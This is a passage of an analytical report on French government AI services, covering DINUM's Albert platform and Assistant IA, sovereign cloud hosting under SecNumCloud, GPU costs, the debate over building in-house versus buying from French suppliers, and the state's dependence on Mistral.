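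The 2023 doctrine also applies the hosting rule to shared software for public servants, so Assistant IA needs a qualified commercial host if it handles particularly sensitive data. A ministry that connects Albert to one application knows roughly which documents will pass through it, but nobody can know this in advance for a general assistant, because any official may paste any file into it. The government could forbid officials to paste sensitive files, but it would have to rely on every official to recognise one. Imperatrice linked the ban on ChatGPT to the protection of the state's sensitive data, so it would be odd to put ChatGPT's replacement on an unqualified host.

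Valentin's last question has a fairly clear answer under the government's February 2026 definition, which explicitly includes hosting. Even with a French model, the assistant would fail both of Schaer's tests if its host were subject to American law and the state had no substitute ready. If the assistant runs on Outscale or Nubo, the objection does not apply, and the government would lose nothing by saying so.

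### Enough machines to run it on

Qualified hosting became easier to find in the autumn of 2026. Ten days after the August order took effect, OVHcloud announced that it had obtained SecNumCloud qualification for a public cloud offer, SNC Cloud Platform (Boero, 2026, *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*). Numspot, another French cloud company, had also obtained it for its infrastructure service (LeMagIT, 2026, *SecNumCloud*). Orange Business followed in October with dedicated infrastructure (Le Monde Informatique, *Orange muscle son offre SecNumCloud*). The August order can hardly have caused the first two qualifications, given how much auditing comes beforehand, but companies had known since 2024 that a legal requirement was coming.

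A qualified cloud is of little use to Albert without graphics processors. Outscale has them, but it is unclear how many of its competitors offer them within a qualified service, or how much extra they charge. Mensch's figure for ordinary rental, about 20,000 euros a year per processor, is a lower bound on the qualified price. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, DINUM's two candidates for the autumn, together need nine processors at two bytes per parameter, which would cost about 180,000 euros a year at the ordinary rate. If DINUM ran an ordinary and an accredited version of Albert side by side, it would pay about 360,000 euros a year, plus any extra charge for the qualified machines.

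The state is also paying for new capacity. Loupia (2026), in *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance*, reported in October that the state had granted 20 million euros to Cloud Temple, Thales, Bull, Vates and the CEA, a public research body, to build a French cloud and AI service for sensitive data by the end of 2028. The grant can pay for a good deal of engineering, but not for a large fleet of machines. At Mensch's price, it would rent 1,000 processors for one year, about a quarter of the number that Mistral used to train Large 4.

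Hosts from other European countries may also become eligible to serve French ministries. Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud* describes a certification scheme in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act that draws on France's SecNumCloud. French doctrine already accepts an equivalent European qualification, so a German or Italian host could qualify if the European scheme proves as strict.

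A ministry may also be able to buy the model and the qualified hosting together. On 15 September 2026, Numspot and Mistral announced a managed AI service on Numspot's cloud, and Boero (2026), in *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle*, reported that they were starting to have it qualified. Numspot's infrastructure had already qualified, but the AI service needs its own qualification. Numspot's founders include the public investor Banque des Territoires and Dassault Systèmes, the parent company of Albert's current host. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) reports that the service uses Mistral's models and tools and is intended for public bodies and regulated companies. If it qualifies, ministries will be able to buy much of what Albert offers from French companies, on a host that meets the state's strictest rules.

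## Building in-house or buying from French companies

If ministries can buy a French model and a qualified host together, DINUM has to explain why the state should keep building its own AI services. For Albert, DINUM rents processors from Outscale and runs models that other organisations trained, so it mainly contributes the software that connects them. The dispute is over who should supply that software and who should choose the models and processors it uses.

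### What the state gains by building

Schaer's main argument to the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 was that a ministry without engineers has to take a supplier's word for what a product does and how hard it would be to replace. She said that the state employs few developers and that some ministries hand 80 or even 90 per cent of their digital work to contractors. Suppliers can exploit this lack of expertise, and Schaer mentioned recent cases in which licence prices had risen as much as fivefold. The Urssaf, the agencies that collect social security contributions, had managed to switch from the American company Oracle's databases to PostgreSQL, which is open-source.

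The Urssaf needed engineers who could move its data, but it did not have to write its own database software. Its example therefore supports in-house skill more than in-house products. Schaer answered that engineers keep their skills by using them. She said that contributing to open-source code was the best way to maintain a team's expertise, and that it also helped DINUM recruit. This is plausible, since few good engineers want a job that only involves supervising contractors.

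She also argued that the state should rent or buy its graphics processors together, because ministries do not all use AI at the same time. Suppose one ministry needs eight processors in the morning and two in the afternoon, and another needs two and then eight. They need sixteen if each rents its own, but only ten if they share. At the ordinary price Mensch gave, about 20,000 euros per processor per year, sharing saves about 120,000 euros annually. The saving shrinks if both ministries are busy at the same hours, which may well happen with an assistant for office work.

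Ministries had been duplicating each other's work. *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier et al., 2026), a report by three state inspectorates, noted that DINUM had counted more than 140 AI products across the state. Some ministries had no projects and one had 74. Several had separately developed general-purpose tools, such as GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG. The inspectors recommended that administrations share processors and hosting. The state could also do this through one large contract with a private supplier, so the case for pooling doesn't depend on whether the state writes the software itself.

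Reuse is a better reason to write open code. In 2024, DINUM and its German partners built a test version of Docs, a shared text editor, within months. DINUM also reused an email component from the German office suite without further investment. Companies can reuse DINUM's code and sell services based on it. But Schaer's examples all came from office software and messaging. Albert's gateway has an equally permissive licence, and the gateway's value as shared code depends on how many other organisations adopt and improve it.

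### The quarrel over LaSuite

The deputies' questions to Schaer about competition with private companies concerned LaSuite, DINUM's set of office tools, not Albert. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, opened the hearing by saying that DINUM had made itself a software publisher. Chatelain later asked Schaer what she would say to companies that saw LaSuite as a competitor.

These companies have a serious case. The government says it wants French software companies to grow, but when the Prime Minister tells ministries to use DINUM's Visio, a firm that sells them videoconferencing loses them as customers. It cannot win them back with a better product, and it loses a reference that would have helped it sell elsewhere.

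Schaer replied that DINUM was not a publisher, because it operated open-source components and contributed to them. This distinction matters little to a company that has lost a customer. Her stronger answer was that DINUM had limited what it imposed. Only three tools are exclusive: Tchap, Visio and FranceTransfert, a service for sending large files. The state wants full control of these because it relies on them in a crisis. Ministries can still use other products instead of Docs or the spreadsheet Grist.

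DINUM had also made a concession on file sharing. It used to buy one product, Resana, for all ministries, but in March 2026 it announced that each could choose its own, which Schaer said the industry had strongly demanded. Resana was a commercial product, so the companies were objecting to a single central purchase, not to public code. Every company that failed to win a central contract for AI would probably raise the same objection.

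LaSuite also had foreign opponents. Chatelain said the Business Software Alliance, which she described as representing Google, Microsoft and Amazon, disliked the new French policy. Its objections are irrelevant to whether DINUM harms French firms.

French cloud companies could make a similar complaint about Albert, since Scaleway, OVHcloud and Cloud Temple sell access to many of the same models. But ministries can still choose those companies, at least until ARIANE publishes its list of compulsory services. Two French firms, Outscale and Mistral, also earn money from Albert through contracts with DINUM. The complaint would be much stronger if Albert were compulsory and DINUM bought all its capacity from one host.

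### What public orders could do

In May 2026, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, argued for buying from French companies. She said that start-ups and other companies needed orders above all, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026). An order brings a company revenue and demanding users and shows other customers that the product works, while free code from the state does none of this directly.

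Le Hénanff pointed to the cloud, where the state had combined SecNumCloud, public orders and support for suppliers. Schaer's figures fit this account. Seven companies had obtained the SecNumCloud qualification by April, and the state's orders from private cloud providers grew by just over 60 per cent in 2025. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as ministries moved to the cloud, but they can now choose from several French suppliers.

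The state has spent much less on AI. According to Letier and colleagues, from 2023 to 2025 DINUM committed 8.7 million euros to AI, the ministries 26.2 million and France Travail, the public employment service, 18.7 million. The total was 53.6 million, or about 18 million a year. Mistral told the Assemblée nationale that it was aiming for a billion euros of revenue by the end of 2026. Even if all this money had gone to Mistral, it would have provided less than 2 per cent of that amount a year.

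Public orders on this scale can therefore do little for Mistral, though a single contract of a million euros could transform a company with twenty employees. DINUM's own work also takes little business away from industry, since its AI commitments came to less than 3 million euros a year and part of that already goes to suppliers. Companies that want larger orders would gain more by persuading the ministries to spend more than by getting Albert closed.

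The government has promised industry money in other forms. In June 2026 the Prime Minister announced 655 million euros of additional public investment in AI, about twelve times what DINUM, the ministries and France Travail had committed in three years. The source of the money is not yet clear. In October, Boero (2026) reported in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* that the investment did not appear clearly in the 2027 budget bill.

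### Rules that favour buying

The state's purchasing policy has moved towards the companies' position since 2025. In April 2025 the state called for AI products that could serve public bodies. DINUM announced that any organisation with legal status in the European Union could apply, including large software publishers, start-ups and non-profit associations. It then published a list of the products, showing whether each could run on a SecNumCloud host. Schaer said that very few could at the time. This shortage was a good reason for DINUM to assemble its own service in 2025, but it is a weaker one now that more companies have qualified hosting.

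The Prime Minister's circular of February 2026 requires ministries to look first for an existing solution, either a digital commons or an off-the-shelf product, and allows them to commission custom software only as a last resort. Le Hénanff called this a "make or buy" doctrine. Soon afterwards, the government required ministries to consult DINUM before buying online software that costs more than 2 million euros a year.

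Under these rules, a ministry could hardly justify building another gateway like Albert's from scratch. Albert is easier to justify because it already exists. The circular treats commons and commercial products equally, so the state could in principle write a tool, publish the code and then treat it as an existing solution. DINUM's definition of a commons partly guards against this by requiring a community of contributors. A program that only DINUM maintains would not qualify, even under an open licence.

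On 10 September 2026 the government signed its pact with the software and security industry. The other signatories were the state-backed committee for the trusted software sector, the digital industry's trade body Numeum, and Hexatrust, an association of French cybersecurity and cloud companies. The three-year agreement is renewable. Companies and officials will meet in working groups to define the state's needs, set standards and test products. According to DINUM, the first groups will cover office suites, which are also the subject of the quarrel over LaSuite, AI tools that test systems by trying to break into them, and software to protect critical infrastructure. None of these first groups is about a shared service like Albert.

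The pact's entry criteria are narrower than those of the 2025 call. A German company could answer the call, but it cannot join the pact without a head office and industrial capacity in France. DINUM says the pact gives nobody privileged access to public contracts, so the German company can still bid, but it would have to meet needs and standards that its French competitors helped to define. This is hard to reconcile with the February circular, which treats only non-European suppliers as a risk.

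### Assistant IA, part built and part bought

Assistant IA combines building in-house with buying from French companies. Under the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), signed on 13 November, DINUM committed to providing a chat assistant running on Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. The assistant was part of a wider trial of Mistral's proprietary models on dedicated SecNumCloud infrastructure at Outscale. The trial was to last until June 2026 and help the state decide what to buy afterwards. The finance ministry agreed to contribute up to 129,849 euros, which was only its share of the cost.

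DINUM runs the assistant under its own name and is developing links between its interface and LaSuite. Mistral had instead hoped to offer its own assistant, le Chat, to all 5.7 million public servants, which was the ultimate aim given on its page about the partnership, *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026). By keeping its own interface, the state can change the model without asking staff to learn a new tool.

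On 16 June 2026 the government began extending the assistant from 10,000 testers to about a million of the state's 2.6 million employees. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026), a report based on news agencies, put the cost of installing it at around 700,000 euros, or 70 cents per person. Running it may cost much more. In the first six months, DINUM counted just over half a million messages from the 10,000 testers, or about two a week each. At that rate, a million people would send about two million messages a week, about twenty times the number of requests that Albert API handled in September.

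By October the government was worried about its overall AI spending. La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026) reported that the government was considering limits on public employees' use of AI and had asked DINUM to draw up rules urgently. Suppliers often charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, so costs rise with every request. A state that rents its own processors pays a fixed price until it needs more capacity. Renting shared processors therefore suits heavy, steady use, while paying by the token suits occasional use.

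The directorate for public transformation (DITP) evaluated the trial with DINUM and a group of researchers. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the testers surveyed at the finance and justice ministries found the assistant useful for their job, and 65 per cent would recommend it to a colleague. Two thirds thought it saved them time at work. The evaluators also gave small groups of volunteers two tasks, one with the assistant and one without, and two markers graded the results out of 20.

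| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to a chain of emails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summarising a document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

These modest gains come from about 30 people, and DITP warned against applying them to the whole civil service. The surveys are also biased, since 86 per cent of respondents belonged to the top category of civil servants and only a fifth of the testers were new to generative AI. At the finance ministries, replies fell from 1,359 in December to 465 in June, and people who had lost interest in the assistant may have been less likely to answer.

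Critics of the choice can also point out that 57 per cent of those surveyed said other generative AI tools met their needs better. One tester found ChatGPT's answers fuller and better structured. Carbon (2026), in *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, an opinion piece in the free-market journal Contrepoints, argued that the state had picked a tool that served its staff poorly. That goes too far, given how many found it useful. But if most testers prefer other tools, they may keep using them. In the same survey, 56 per cent said they now used non-sovereign tools less often at work, which leaves many who had not cut back or had never used them.

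This result is not enough to judge public software, because the testers compared complete commercial products with a DINUM interface combined with a Mistral model. Short answers could come from the model or from the way DINUM set it up. To separate the two, DINUM could put several models behind the same interface and ask users to rate the answers without knowing which model produced them. This test would have been useful before the rollout, which the government announced in the same month as the final survey.

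### The customs service's assistant

The customs service has an assistant for a narrower task, answering officers' plain-language questions about the new customs code, which is much denser than the old one. Le Monde Informatique's *Les douanes lancent un assistant IA avec Mistral et Outscale* reports that the service launched the tool with Mistral and Outscale. DINUM relies on the same two French companies, one to supply the model and the other to run the machines, so building and buying differ less here than the debate suggests.

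Letier and colleagues proposed a sensible division of labour. The state would provide general tools and shared infrastructure, while each administration chose specialised tools for its own work. Customs officers know which questions about the customs code are hard and can recognise a wrong answer, but DINUM would have to learn this from them. A general assistant needs much less of this knowledge, and there is little to gain from a separate one for each ministry.

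The customs tool is evidence that an administration can get a specialised assistant from French suppliers, but the state is badly equipped to judge whether this is cheaper than using Albert. The inspectors found that the costs of AI projects were hard to estimate and often exceeded forecasts. They also criticised MAREVA 2, the state's method for assessing digital projects, because it leaves out indirect costs and doesn't cover a product's whole life. These omissions can make either option look cheaper than it is, since a ministry may forget the salaries of the engineers who maintain its own software, or the cost of leaving a supplier after five years.

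### Relying on Mistral

Mistral supplies the model for Assistant IA and the customs tool, and Numspot's planned service will also use Mistral's models. Ministries that buy from different hosts may therefore depend on one French company for the model. If Mistral raised its prices or changed its strategy, several services would be affected at once. Because its annual orders are small compared with Mistral's revenue target, the state could not expect much influence over the company's decisions.

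This dependence is less dangerous than dependence on an American supplier, because French courts and ministers have more authority over a company in Paris. It still fails Schaer's test of replaceability where the models are proprietary, as they were in the trial agreement. DINUM may be able to reduce the risk without changing supplier by using models whose weights it can keep, such as Mistral Medium 3.5, which it also serves through Albert under a modified open licence.

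Cédric O, a former digital minister, joined Mistral as a "co-founding adviser" and early shareholder. His role raises a question of fairness between suppliers and gives the state another reason to choose its models through open competition and to publish how it compared them.

The inspectors recommended that DINUM and the state's purchasing directorate write standard contract clauses to guarantee reversibility and settle who owns the data. These clauses give a ministry the right to leave a supplier, but it also needs an alternative, and DINUM's own software is most useful for providing one. Albert's gateway already connects to models from several makers, and DINUM could regularly run Assistant IA on one of them for a day to find out what stops working.
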